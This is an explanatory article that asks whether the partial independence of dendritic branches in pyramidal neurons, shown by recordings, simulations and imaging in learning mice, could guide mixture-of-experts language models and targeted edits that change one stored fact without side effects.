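# Local plasticity in dendrites and targeted edits to neural networks

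## What dendritic branches, expert networks and targeted edits are

Dendrites are the branched extensions through which a neuron receives most of its input. Many neuroscientists now think that a single branch can process its inputs, and change the strength of its connections, partly on its own. They long treated dendrites as passive cables that carried signals to the cell body. A trained artificial neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of shared numbers, called parameters, and changing some of them to correct one answer often alters others. Separate branches might avoid this problem, which is why they interest people who build these networks.

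The hope is to build neural networks from parts about as separate as dendritic branches, so that engineers could correct a trained model in one place without side effects elsewhere. Judging whether this could work requires some background on neurons, language models that contain many internal subnetworks ("experts"), and methods for editing a model after training.

### The pyramidal neuron and the point neuron

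Much of the argument rests on the pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex and hippocampus. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, describe its cell body as a rounded pyramid, with an apical dendrite rising from the tip and several shorter basal dendrites spreading sideways. *Pyramidal Neurons Are Not Generalizable Building Blocks of Cortical Networks* lists the parts of the apical dendrite as a main trunk, oblique side branches and a tuft in the outermost layer of the cortex. A single axon carries the cell's output.

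Other neurons connect to the cell at synapses. A pyramidal neuron may have around 30,000 excitatory synapses, which make it more likely to fire, and fewer than 2,000 inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen or weaken with experience, a capacity called plasticity.

Different parts of a neuron receive different inputs. According to Hu and colleagues, basal dendrites mainly receive feedforward input from the senses, while apical dendrites mainly receive feedback about context from other brain areas. Among interneurons, the local inhibitory cells, those that express somatostatin tend to target the dendrites of pyramidal neurons and those that express parvalbumin tend to target the cell body, according to *Dendritic growth and synaptic organization from activity-independent cues and local activity-dependent plasticity*. Stokes, Teeter and Isaacson (2014) found in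 *Single dendrite-targeting interneurons generate branch-specific inhibition* that one interneuron in the olfactory cortex can act on particular branches of a cell. Such inhibition could serve as a gate, a signal that sets how strongly a compartment takes part in processing a given input.

A compartment is any part of a neuron or network that can be active and can change partly independently of the rest. Neuroscientists disagree about which parts of a pyramidal neuron qualify. Hu and colleagues mention proposals ranging from entire dendritic regions to single spines, the tiny protrusions that carry most excitatory synapses. They choose the branch, but note that spines may be even smaller compartments. A dendritic branch here is a stretch of the neuron's input tree that can sum its inputs nonlinearly before they reach the cell body. This means that two inputs arriving together can have a larger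 effect than the sum of their separate effects, for instance because together they set off a dendritic spike, a brief electrical event within the dendrite.

The artificial neuron in nearly all current networks has no such geography. It is a point neuron, which multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f:

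y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Swapping any two inputs along with their weights doesn't change y, but the same swap between two branches of a pyramidal neuron could change the cell's response. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022) trace this simplification to 1907.

### Training and forgetting

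Training sets the weights. The network receives an example and produces an output, and a loss function measures the gap between that output and the desired one as a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first, calculating how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with new examples. In *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing*, Pagkalos, Makarov and Poirazi (2023) list among this procedure's drawbacks that it calculates gradients for the entire network at every step and that it sends errors backwards along connections in a way that real neurons probably cannot.

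The change to a weight in an early layer thus depends on errors far downstream. A local learning rule instead changes a connection using only signals available at that connection, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins.

Networks trained by gradient descent can forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts an experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a network the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds, accuracy on the old sums dropped from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and after 15 rounds in total the network got none of them right.

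The training algorithm had worked as designed. The loss measured errors only on the new sums, so training adjusted the weights to fit those sums, even though the old answers depended on the same weights. This is an example of interference, in which a change made for one input or task alters the output on another. Catastrophic forgetting is severe interference, in which a network loses much of its earlier ability when it learns something new.

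The shared weights that cause a network to forget earlier tasks also let it generalise from examples it has seen to new ones, and French thinks both effects have the same cause. He had argued earlier that forgetting comes largely from overlap, where different inputs activate the same internal units. Making the activity sparser, so that fewer units respond to each input, reduced forgetting, but in some studies it also made the networks worse at handling new examples. A design with separate compartments may face the same trade-off.

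### Transformers, experts and adapters

Today's large language models are transformers, the standard architecture for such models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main components, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention lets the vector at one position draw on earlier positions, so the vector for "she" can pick up information from an earlier "Anna Berg". The feed-forward layer is a small network of point neurons that processes each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

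Neither component replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, in the scheme that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

state after the block = state before the block + attention output + feed-forward output

The running sum is called the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition that it is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. This complicates editing a model, because whatever an altered component adds to the stream is part of the input to every component after it.

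A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward layer of a block with many parallel feed-forward layers, called experts. A router, a small learned component, uses each token's vector to compute a probability for each expert. Only the experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts in each MoE layer, of which the router picks 8 per token. The main advantage of this design is that a model can have a great many parameters but use few of them at a time. It also means that, within one MoE layer, a token's training signal changes only the router and the experts that processed the token. The attention components, which all tokens share,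 still change every time.

Without correction, a router tends to choose a few experts more often than the rest. Those experts then receive more training, which makes the router choose them even more. Developers counter this with load balancing, usually by adding a term to the loss that penalises uneven use or by correcting the router's scores. Load balancing regulates how much work each expert gets regardless of subject matter, so one expert may process both commas and chemistry even when the load is perfectly balanced.

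Low-rank adapters are another way to change a model by training only a few numbers. The engineer freezes an existing weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension (the rank) of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) presents this kind of split, between a frozen backbone and a small trainable part, as a way to add information without losing the old. Despite the low count, the product BA generally has a non-zero value in every position of W, and the adapter operates on every token unless someone adds a switch.

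### What a targeted edit is

A targeted edit is a change to a trained model that should alter one piece of its behaviour and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose the training text described Anna Berg, an invented person, as an employee of Norvik Shipping, and she has since moved to Calder Hospital. The developer could retrain the model on corrected text, which is slow and expensive, or try to change only the stored employer. After a successful edit, the model answers "Calder Hospital" when someone asks where Berg works, however they word the question. Arguably, it should also get the implications of the new fact right, such as that Berg now works in health care.

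A side effect may involve facts related to the edited one. The model might now place Berg's former colleague Jonas Holm at the hospital too, describe Norvik as a medical company, or give a wrong birthplace for Berg. An edit may also affect unrelated abilities where few people would think to look, for example by making arithmetic slightly worse. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on prior data. The same idea gives a workable definition of a side effect as a changed output on any input that the edit was not meant to affect.

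The limits of the intended changes are not always obvious. If Berg used to run Norvik's Oslo office, should the model still name Berg as its head? Someone has to decide such cases before the edit, because afterwards almost any result can be described as intended.

### Three claims about locality

Writers on dendrites and on model editing can mean different things by "local". A learning rule is local if each connection changes using only the signals available at that connection. Parameter locality means that only a small, known subset of parameters changes. Behavioural locality means that only the intended outputs change, which is what a developer cares about when editing a model's answer about Berg's employer.

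A local learning rule can still change parameters throughout a network, so it does not guarantee parameter locality. Suppose a connection grows stronger whenever the two units it joins are active together. Each change depends only on those two units' signals, but a sentence such as "Anna Berg works at Calder Hospital" activates units all over the network. Every connection between two active units then strengthens, and there may be millions of them.

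Parameter locality also does not guarantee behavioural locality. Even if the developer changes only one matrix in one feed-forward layer, that matrix still processes every token of every text. The vectors for Anna Berg and Jonas Holm could plausibly be similar at that point in the network, since the two appear in the same sentences about the same firm. If they are, an adjustment that associates Berg with the hospital will tend to associate Holm with it too.

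A change to that one matrix also need not come from a local rule, because the developer can calculate it by backpropagation, which is not local. A method can also aim for behavioural locality while letting any parameter change. Marek and colleagues, for example, train whole models on new material while penalising any shift in the models' predictions on samples of the earlier kind.

### From branches to safe edits

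The argument that leads from neurons to editable networks is a chain with five links:

1. Dendritic branches are separate, in that one can be active without the others.
2. Their plasticity is separate too, so synapses on one branch can change while those on another stay as they were.
3. This separation protects memories: new learning on one branch spares what another branch stores.
4. Artificial networks can copy the arrangement with compartments of their own.
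5. Copying it makes edits safe.

Researchers have already published most of this. Pagkalos and colleagues write that dendrites reduce catastrophic forgetting by allowing some synapses to be updated while others remain unchanged, and they describe artificial networks built on related ideas. Hu and colleagues argue similarly but do not regard dendritic mechanisms as universally optimal solutions for AI. Both reviews concern continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. Extending their arguments to safe edits is a larger step than it looks, because two tasks in a forgetting experiment may have little in common, whereas Berg and Holm appear in nearly identical sentences. A network that keeps tasks separate could still fail to separate these two employees of the same company.

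All the dendritic branches of a neuron feed the same cell body and axon, and all the experts in a layer write to the same residual stream. Storing information in separate branches or experts therefore does not by itself keep its effects separate.

Mixtures of experts consist of parallel parts controlled by a gate, and they work very well, but their history does not support the claim that the chain holds. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, proposed them to reduce interference when a single network has to learn different subtasks. They derived the method from competitive learning and statistical mixture models, not from dendrites, and tested it on telling four vowels apart.

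Jacobs and colleagues called their experts "local" because each expert's weights were decoupled from those of the others, and because each expert would often handle only a small region of the possible inputs. Both properties depended on making the experts compete for each case. An earlier version blended their outputs, so each expert had to correct the error left by the others, and a change in one altered the training signal for all. Competition still left some indirect coupling, because a change in one expert could lead the gate to reassign cases among the rest. By the end of training, only two or three of the four or eight experts were in use, a tendency that load balancing now counteracts. Modern MoE layers again add up the outputs of several experts per token, which brings back some of the coupling that the 1991 design was meant to remove.

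Experts and dendritic branches resemble each other despite having separate origins. The resemblance may hint that they solve a similar problem, but it is not evidence that either confines the effects of a change. Researchers have to measure that separately in neurons and in networks.

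## Recordings from single neurons: how separate dendritic branches are

The first two links of the chain are that branches are separate in their activity and in their plasticity. Physiologists test both by recording from single neurons, usually in slices of rat brain kept alive in a dish. A fine glass pipette attached to the cell measures its voltage while electrodes or flashes of laser light activate chosen synapses. The recordings partly support both claims. Neurons have compartments, but these can be smaller or larger than a branch, and their borders shift with the input the cell receives.

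### How a branch produces its own spike

The most important local event here is the NMDA spike. It is named after one type of receptor for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, and it begins when axons release glutamate onto a group of spines at nearly the same time. The glutamate binds to AMPA and NMDA receptors. The AMPA receptors open immediately and let in positive ions, which briefly depolarise the spine (make its inside less negative). At the resting voltage, a magnesium ion plugs the NMDA receptor's channel, but enough depolarisation drives the magnesium out, and sodium and calcium flow in. Augusto and Gambino (2019) explain in *Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?* that this current can last for tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

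The current depolarises the branch further, which unblocks more NMDA receptors, which let in more current. Magó, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic Plasticity Depends on the Fine-Scale Input Pattern in Thin Dendrites*, simulated a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampal area CA1 and used this expression for the unblocked conductance g at a voltage of V millivolts:

g = g₀ / (1 + e^(−0.071 V) / 4.3)

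At −70 mV, close to rest, g is about 3% of its maximum g₀. It rises to 20% at −40 mV and 51% at −20 mV, so a modest depolarization from neighbouring synapses can start a runaway process. According to work that Augusto and Gambino review, about ten clustered spines can be enough to start it in an outer dendrite, as can 20 spread along a longer stretch.

Where the branch joins its parent, the current spreads into a much larger area of membrane and the voltage drops steeply. NMDA receptors on the neighbouring branch can't restore it unless they have also bound glutamate. The spike therefore tends to die out at the branch point, and little of it reaches the cell body. Faster dendritic spikes, which depend on sodium channels, fail in a similar way. Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2015), in *Dendritic sodium spikes are required for long-term potentiation at distal synapses*, recorded large and small spikes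 in the apical dendrites of CA1 neurons but none between 30 and 40 mV. This gap exists because a spike that fails at a branch point loses most of its height over a very short distance.

### The two-layer neuron

If each branch has its own threshold, a single weighted sum no longer describes the cell. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network*, simulated a CA1 neuron in detail and proposed that it works like a small network. Each branch adds up its own inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped function s. The cell body then adds up the results and applies a threshold function g. In symbols:

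y = g(a₁ · s(Σᵢ wᵢ₁xᵢ₁) + a₂ · s(Σᵢ wᵢ₂xᵢ₂) + …)

Here xᵢⱼ is the activity of input i on branch j, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its synapse, and aⱼ is how strongly branch j drives the cell body. If s stays near zero until a branch receives two inputs at once, two active synapses have a large effect when they share a branch and almost none when they are on separate branches.

According to the formula, two inputs to the same branch should, over some range of strengths, together produce more than the sum of their separate effects, whereas the effects of inputs to different branches should just add. An experiment published in 2004 tested this on layer 5 pyramidal neurons in slices of rat cortex. The experimenters placed two electrodes beside thin dendrites, activated them separately and then together, and recorded the response at the cell body.

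When the electrodes were 20 to 40 micrometres apart on the same branch, the responses to weak inputs added linearly. Once the combined response reached about 3.3 mV, it grew to more than two and a half times the sum of the separate responses. Very strong inputs produced slightly less than the sum, usually because one input alone had already triggered a spike. In 14 experiments on 13 neurons, responses to inputs on different branches added almost linearly over a wide range. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors eliminated the extra response to same-branch inputs in seven of ten neurons and greatly reduced it in the other three.

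These results fit the formula, except that two sites more than about 80 micrometres apart on the same branch also added linearly, so a long branch can contain several compartments. The test kept the cell below its firing threshold and activated only two sites at a time, whereas a neuron in a working brain receives input at many synapses at once.

### How independence depends on distance, input and inhibition

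Wybo, Torben-Nielsen and colleagues (2019), in *Electrical Compartmentalization in Neurons*, argue that experiments with few inputs make branches look more separate than they are. When input arrives continuously, even a small voltage that crosses a branch point can push synapses on the other side over their threshold. To measure separation, Wybo and colleagues use impedance, the voltage change that a unit of injected current causes. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the changes at two sites when current enters at that same site, and Z₁₂ the change at one site when current enters at the other. Their index of independence is:

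I = (Z₁ + Z₂) / (2Z₁₂) − 1

The index, I, is zero when the two sites coincide. For two similar sites, the fraction of a steady voltage at one that reaches the other is 1/(1 + I). That is half at an index of 1, a quarter at 3 and about 9% at 10. Distance along the dendrite and branch points generally raise the index.

To find the index value at which branches become independent, Wybo and colleagues simulated two branches under continuous random input and compared them with a control version in which each branch responded only to the long-term average of activity elsewhere. At an index of 3, input to one branch still reshaped the NMDA spike on the other. At about 10, the two versions behaved almost identically, so the group took 10 as a rule of thumb. By that standard, their model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron had far fewer independent compartments than branches, and their models of two smaller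 cells, a cortical stellate cell and a hippocampal granule cell, had no independent compartments at rest. They also calculated the index from earlier recordings of real basal dendrites, and the values matched those of the model. This supports the model's impedances, but the threshold of 10 still comes from simulation.

*Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* uses a different criterion, looking for NMDA spikes that can occur at the same time while barely affecting each other. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports about 25 such spikes in a model of a human neuron from layers 2 and 3, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. *Parallel Computational Subunits in Dentate Granule Cells Generate Multiple Place Fields* describes independent learning on the branches of a simulated granule cell, the type in which Wybo and colleagues found no compartments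 at rest. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the criteria, since a branch can produce its own recognisable spike while its neighbours still influence the timing. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023) treats the exact degree of separation as an open question.

Whatever the count is, it can change. Inhibitory synapses near a branch point can open channels through which current leaks away before it reaches the sister branch, an effect called shunting. In the apical tuft simulated by Wybo and colleagues, an average inhibitory conductance of 5 nanosiemens was enough to make two sister branches independent. They then gave such a pair a learning task. Both branches received synapses for two stimuli, but each had more synapses for one of them. Without inhibition, the index was 3.0, and the synapses on the two branches strengthened and weakened together. With inhibition, it was 8.5, and each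 branch came to respond to the stimulus for which it had started with more synapses. The branches learned separately even though 8.5 is below the threshold of 10, so the threshold looks more like a point on a gradual scale than a sharp border.

Inhibition of this kind would work as a gate only for some branches. In pyramidal cells, between 5 and 10% of pairs of branch tips had an index from 3 to 10, where extra conductance might be enough to separate them, compared with up to 60% in smaller cells. The inhibition also has to stay local. When Stokes and colleagues simulated between one and ten inhibitory synapses on an apical dendrite, each added synapse spread the effect further through the tree. The effect of general background input is harder to predict, because it makes the membrane leakier, which separates branches, but its random fluctuations also reach many branches at once, which couples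 them.

Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, raise a different doubt about the two-layer formula. They gave a simulated CA1 neuron 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs, patterned like those of an animal running around a circular track, and fitted simpler models to the voltage at its cell body. When they blocked the dendritic sodium channels, a model with one sum and one nonlinear function, much like a point neuron, came within about 2% of the accuracy of a model with several subunits. Separate subunits were clearly needed only to capture the sodium channels' contribution, which was small at the cell body but strongly affected the timing of action potentials.

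This is a serious objection to using the formula to describe the cell's output under natural input. It matters less for learning, because plasticity depends largely on voltage and calcium at the synapse. Synapses could therefore still change branch by branch in a neuron whose output resembles that of a point neuron.

### Plasticity on single branches

Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse. In slices, physiologists usually measure it as a larger response to the same stimulus about half an hour later. In the textbook account, the trigger is a back-propagating action potential. It starts near the cell body and travels out into the dendrites, where it depolarises synapses that have just been active. This signal reaches many branches, so on its own it would do little to confine learning to one of them, though a local spike might.

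Brandalise, Carta and colleagues (2016), in *Dendritic NMDA spikes are necessary for timing-dependent associative LTP*, tested the local trigger in pyramidal neurons of the hippocampal area CA3. They mostly used slices taken from six-day-old rats and cultured for three to four weeks. One drug inside the cell prevented action potentials and another suppressed inhibition. They stimulated axons from other CA3 neurons and, ten milliseconds later, the mossy fibres, a separate input that contacts the neuron closer to the cell body. After 60 pairings, the synapses from CA3 neurons had strengthened by an average of 42% in 13 of 16 cells, while the mossy fibre synapses had not changed. Calcium imaging showed signals about 12 micrometres wide that stayed within individual branches.

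The group then changed how often NMDA spikes occurred. When they held cells at about −74 mV, only 6% of pairings produced a spike, and there was no LTP. In the same cells at about −60 mV, 46% of pairings did, and the synapses strengthened by 58%. In other cells they left action potentials intact. Pairing synaptic input with a single action potential had no effect. Bursts of three set off NMDA spikes on 61% of pairings and strengthened the synapses by 45%. But when the experimenters held down the voltage in the dendrite, the same bursts produced neither NMDA spikes nor LTP. Back-propagating action potentials therefore contributed to LTP at these synapses only because they could help start local NMDA spikes.

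The local trigger varies by location. In the outermost apical dendrites of CA1 neurons, LTP requires sodium spikes. Kim, Hsu and colleagues showed this using a dose of tetrodotoxin low enough to suppress these spikes without weakening synaptic transmission.

A change triggered locally may not stay local. Mossy fibre synapses differ in type and position from those that strengthened, so we can infer little from their stability about similar synapses on the next branch. Magó and colleagues made the more useful comparison in fresh slices from adult rats, using laser light to release glutamate at individual spines on CA1 dendrites. They measured the responses of a few test spines (four, except where the table gives two), stimulated a chosen group of spines 50 times at a rate of three per second, and measured the test spines again 30 to 40 minutes later.

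| Spines stimulated | Local spike? | Later response of test spines (1 = unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.86 |
| Inner part of branch: test spines in a cluster of 12–16 | No | 0.82 |
| Inner part of branch: test spines plus 11 farther out | Yes | 1.98 |
| Outer part of branch: two neighbouring test spines | No | 0.84 |
| Outer part of branch: four neighbouring test spines | No | 1.32 |
| Outer part of branch: four test spines over 17 micrometres | No | 0.91 |
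| Outer part of branch: four test spines over 23 micrometres, plus four others | Yes | 1.52 |
| Only neighbours of the test spines, on the same branch | Yes | 1.25 |
| Only spines on another branch nearby | Yes | 0.77 |

A difference of a few micrometres could affect whether a synapse strengthened. In the outer part of a branch, synapses on four neighbouring spines strengthened without a spike, but those on four spines spread over a longer stretch needed one. Near the inner end, even a large cluster needed a spike.

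The last two rows of the table give the most direct evidence on confinement, because the test spines there received no glutamate while the others were active. On the same branch, at distances of up to about 20 micrometres, at least one test spine strengthened by more than 30% in 20 of 30 experiments. None did in six experiments on another branch, which was only 7 micrometres away through the tissue but 228 micrometres away along the dendrite. Six experiments are few, but they suggest that the strengthening was confined to the branch. Within a branch, a synapse could change even though its own input was silent. If it already stored part of an older memory, the change might well interfere with that memory.

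A branch can also change as a whole. Losonczy, Makara and Magee (2008) found in rat CA1 neurons that changes in potassium channels can strengthen the coupling between local spikes and the cell body on one branch at a time. In the two-layer formula, this plasticity changes aⱼ rather than the individual weights wᵢⱼ that LTP changes, so it alters the effect of every input that helps to set off a spike on branch j.

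Magó and colleagues checked whether greater excitability could explain their results. In their simulations, greater excitability made the local sodium spike rise faster. In eight recordings, however, the spike rose on average as fast at the end of the experiment as at the start. They concluded that the synapses themselves had most likely changed.

### Signals that couple branches

Other signals reach well beyond one branch. Bono and Clopath (2017), in *Modeling somatic and dendritic spike mediated plasticity*, simulated basal dendrites in which every synapse followed the same voltage-based rule. Close to the cell body, back-propagating action potentials drove most of the plasticity. Farther out, where these action potentials arrive weakened, NMDA spikes became the main driver. The rule is local, but the voltage near the cell body reflects the activity of the whole neuron, so the same rule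 can link changes on many branches near the cell body and confine them to a single branch farther out.

In the large pyramidal neurons of layer 5, the two ends of the cell can also amplify each other's activity. Pastorelli, Yegenoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics*, describe how a back-propagating action potential lowers the threshold for a calcium spike in the apical dendrite. Current from the calcium spike then flows down to the cell body, where it can set off a burst of further action potentials. Bursts triggered NMDA spikes in the CA3 experiments, so input to the apical tuft might influence plasticity on basal branches by setting off bursts. This is a guess that combines findings from two types of neuron, and neither group tested the full sequence.

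Plateau potentials can have even wider effects. Physiologists sometimes use the term for a long NMDA spike on one branch, but it can also mean a long depolarisation that involves much of the cell. Augusto and Gambino discuss recordings from living animals in which inputs from area CA3 and the entorhinal cortex combined to produce plateaus in CA1 neurons. A single plateau could strengthen a neuron's inputs enough to give it a new place field, a location where the neuron fires whenever the animal passes through. The mechanism, behavioural-timescale plasticity, can strengthen inputs that were active seconds before or after the plateau. Those inputs may lie on many branches, so what the neuron learns this way need not be stored on any single branch.

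Chemical signals tend to stay closer to where they start than electrical ones. Magó and colleagues mention molecules from strengthened synapses that can affect how readily nearby synapses change later. The longest-lasting forms of LTP depend on newly made proteins, which neighbouring synapses can share, and Govindarajan, Israely and colleagues (2011) concluded that the branch is the preferred unit for this kind of LTP. This sharing spreads plasticity beyond the synapse that started it, but mostly within the branch. Chemical compartments can also be smaller than electrical ones. Calcium may rise in the head of a spine but not in the dendrite next to it, and Wybo and colleagues accept that plasticity could therefore be more local than their index implies.

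### From slices to natural learning

In a slice, the experimenter chooses which synapses are active together, so these recordings don't show whether an ordinary experience activates a tight cluster on one branch. Augusto and Gambino cite evidence from living animals for both clustered and scattered inputs. If the inputs that represent one experience are spread over most of the dendritic tree, each branch will receive inputs from many experiences, and its electrical separation will do little to keep those experiences apart.

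The conditions in a slice may also make branches seem more or less separate than they are in a living brain. Slices lack most of the ongoing input that can couple branches, but Brandalise and colleagues also suppressed inhibition, which can separate them. They caution that a single back-propagating action potential may have a stronger effect in a living animal, where background activity and the chemical signals that regulate neurons are different. Wybo and colleagues wanted to compare their index with simultaneous recordings from two dendrites in a living brain, but no one had made any.

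Half an hour of stronger responses does not amount to a memory either. A slice has no behaviour, so there is no earlier skill for new plasticity to damage or spare. Physiologists can show in a slice that one branch changes while another does not, but not that either stores anything the animal has learned. To show that, they have to follow the same branches in an animal while it learns one task and then another.

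## Imaging in learning animals: whether different memories use different branches

In 2015, Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan published an experiment close to this one, in which mice learned movements such as running forwards and running backwards. As in most of the work below, they gave neurons the gene for a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. They then filmed the dendrites through a small window in the skull with a two-photon microscope, whose laser excites one tiny spot at a time. Dendritic spikes let calcium in, so a branch that lights up has probably had one. The window stayed in place, so they could find the same branches again days later.

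Forward and backward running triggered completely separate patterns of these spikes, which then changed the strength of synapses, according to an NYU Langone Medical Center press release carried by Technology Networks. Kastellakis, Tasciotti and colleagues (2023), in *The dendritic engram*, also describe the two sets of branches as non-overlapping. The spikes occurred in the apical tufts of layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the motor cortex, according to a grant abstract on Grantome, a research funding database. A microscope focused at one depth images only part of a neuron's tuft, so "non-overlapping" applies only to the branches in view.

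Cichon and Gan also switched off the somatostatin interneurons, which control where the spikes occur. The patterns were then no longer separate, and the mice lost what they had just learned.

This experiment is the most direct evidence from animals for the third link of the chain, that separation protects memories. The experimenters disrupted the separation and the memory got worse, whereas imaging alone would have shown only a correlation between tasks and branches. But silencing these interneurons both mixes up the branches and removes inhibition from dendrites throughout the area, so neurons may respond more strongly, and at different times, to everything the animal does. That alone might make a mouse lose a newly learned skill. A cleaner test would make two tasks use the same branches without changing the overall level of inhibition.

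Two tasks are also very few. A mouse learns far more skills in its life than one neuron has tuft branches, so skills must either share branches or use different neurons.

The interneurons also change with learning. Mosso, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-lasting, subtype-specific regulation of somatostatin interneurons during sensory learning*, followed these cells in the touch area of the cortex while mice learned that a stimulus predicted a reward. One subtype came to receive less excitatory input and to respond less to the stimulus. If such cells act as gates, their gating may have changed between one task and the next. Mosso and colleagues did not test this.

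Some support for separate storage comes from anatomy. Kastellakis and colleagues review an experiment in which mice learned to fear a sound. The new spines that then formed in the auditory cortex tended to cluster within stretches of a branch, and they were separate from those that formed when mice learned to fear a different sound. This evidence is correlational, since the experiment didn't test whether moving the spines would mix the fears, but it doesn't rely on telling one calcium signal from another.

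### How often a branch acts alone

Many groups who image dendrites in awake animals see little independence between branches. Most calcium imaging studies have found that activity in the dendrites and the cell body is highly correlated during behaviour, as Kastellakis and colleagues acknowledge. For *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* (2019), Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort imaged the cell body, trunk and tuft of the same neurons almost simultaneously in the visual cortex of awake mice. Signals that spread through the whole tuft dominated the recordings. The tuft and cell body were highly coupled regardless of whether the mouse was watching a stimulus or running.

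Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, traced tuft branches in the auditory cortex back to their cell bodies to identify which branches belonged to the same neuron. For each trial, they divided the number of calcium events in a neuron's tuft branches by the number of branches recorded. This ratio averaged 0.69 for a tone the mice had learned to fear and 0.74 for a harmless one. Branches of the same tuft usually responded together, though occasionally one responded alone.

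Learning can also change a signal that the whole tuft shares. In *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites*, Benezra, Patel and colleagues (2024) tracked tuft-wide calcium spikes in layer 5 neurons while mice learned to distinguish two directions of whisker movement. The spikes became more selective in mice that learned the task for a reward, but not in mice that only felt the same stimuli repeatedly.

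These measurements make complete separation between two tasks look unusual. They also raise a question about Cichon and Gan's method, because they labelled neurons densely. When many labelled tufts intertwine, it is hard to tell which branches belong to the same neuron, and therefore whether an active branch's sister branches were inactive or out of view.

A high average correlation is compatible with local events, because a back-propagating action potential can raise calcium in every branch at once and mask a smaller local signal. In layer 5 neurons of the motor cortex, small, localised calcium signals appear while the cell is silent, whereas calcium rises throughout the tree when it fires. The correlation may therefore reflect the largest events, while plasticity might depend on the smaller ones. Francioni and colleagues also recorded during vision and running, not while a mouse was learning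 two competing tasks.

Some groups now try to remove the shared events before analysing the rest. In *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that after fear learning, the spines that responded most to the feared tone were also the most likely to be active at the same time as other spines on the same dendrite. A back-propagating action potential could produce that pattern by lighting up all the spines together. When the team excluded the pairs of spines that such events probably dominated, the relationship remained.

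Calcium imaging alone can't settle whether different memories use different branches, and voltage imaging has so far not supported the strong version of that claim. In layer 2/3 neurons of anaesthetised and awake mice, voltage rose and fell together across most of the dendritic tree, with only weak signs of electrical separation within individual branches. Local events probably do occur in living animals, but it is still unclear whether they are common enough to keep memories separate.

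### Different learning in the tuft and the basal dendrites

Separation is easier to find between whole regions of the dendritic tree. Godenzini and colleagues played mice two tones, 5 and 15 kHz, and paired one of them, chosen at random, with a mild foot shock. The next day the mice froze, a sign of fear, for 68.5% of the time during the shock tone and 12.3% during the other. The group then anaesthetised mice that had learned the difference and imaged the dendrites of layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons while playing both tones.

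In trained mice, the peak calcium response in the tuft was 0.74 for the shock tone and 0.58 for the harmless one (as a fraction of resting brightness). Mice without the training showed no such difference. In the basal dendrites of trained mice, the responses were 0.78 and 0.90, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fear learning had therefore changed responses in the tuft and left those in the basal dendrites largely unchanged.

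The cell's output changed as well. Neurons fired 0.53 times per second during the shock tone, against 0.44 during the other. Applying an NMDA receptor blocker to the surface of the cortex, close to the tuft, sharply reduced firing and eliminated the difference between the tones. This is causal evidence that the extra firing needed NMDA receptors in the upper layers. The new response appeared only in the tuft, yet it altered the action potentials that the neuron sent to every cell downstream, so confining a change to part of a neuron can give little protection against wider effects.

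Godenzini and colleagues could not tell whether the tuft's own synapses had strengthened or the axons that reach the tuft had become more active. They also studied only one memory per mouse, so they could not test whether a new memory in the tuft spares an older one in the basal dendrites. Regele-Blasco and Palmer (2024), in *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, suggest that learning confined to one region of the dendrites could favour the inputs that arrive there. In the sensory cortex, this would amplify feedback from other brain areas at the tuft without amplifying sensory input at the basal dendrites. That would be useful, but it would separate only two or three regions, while the argument from branches needs dozens of branches that can change separately.

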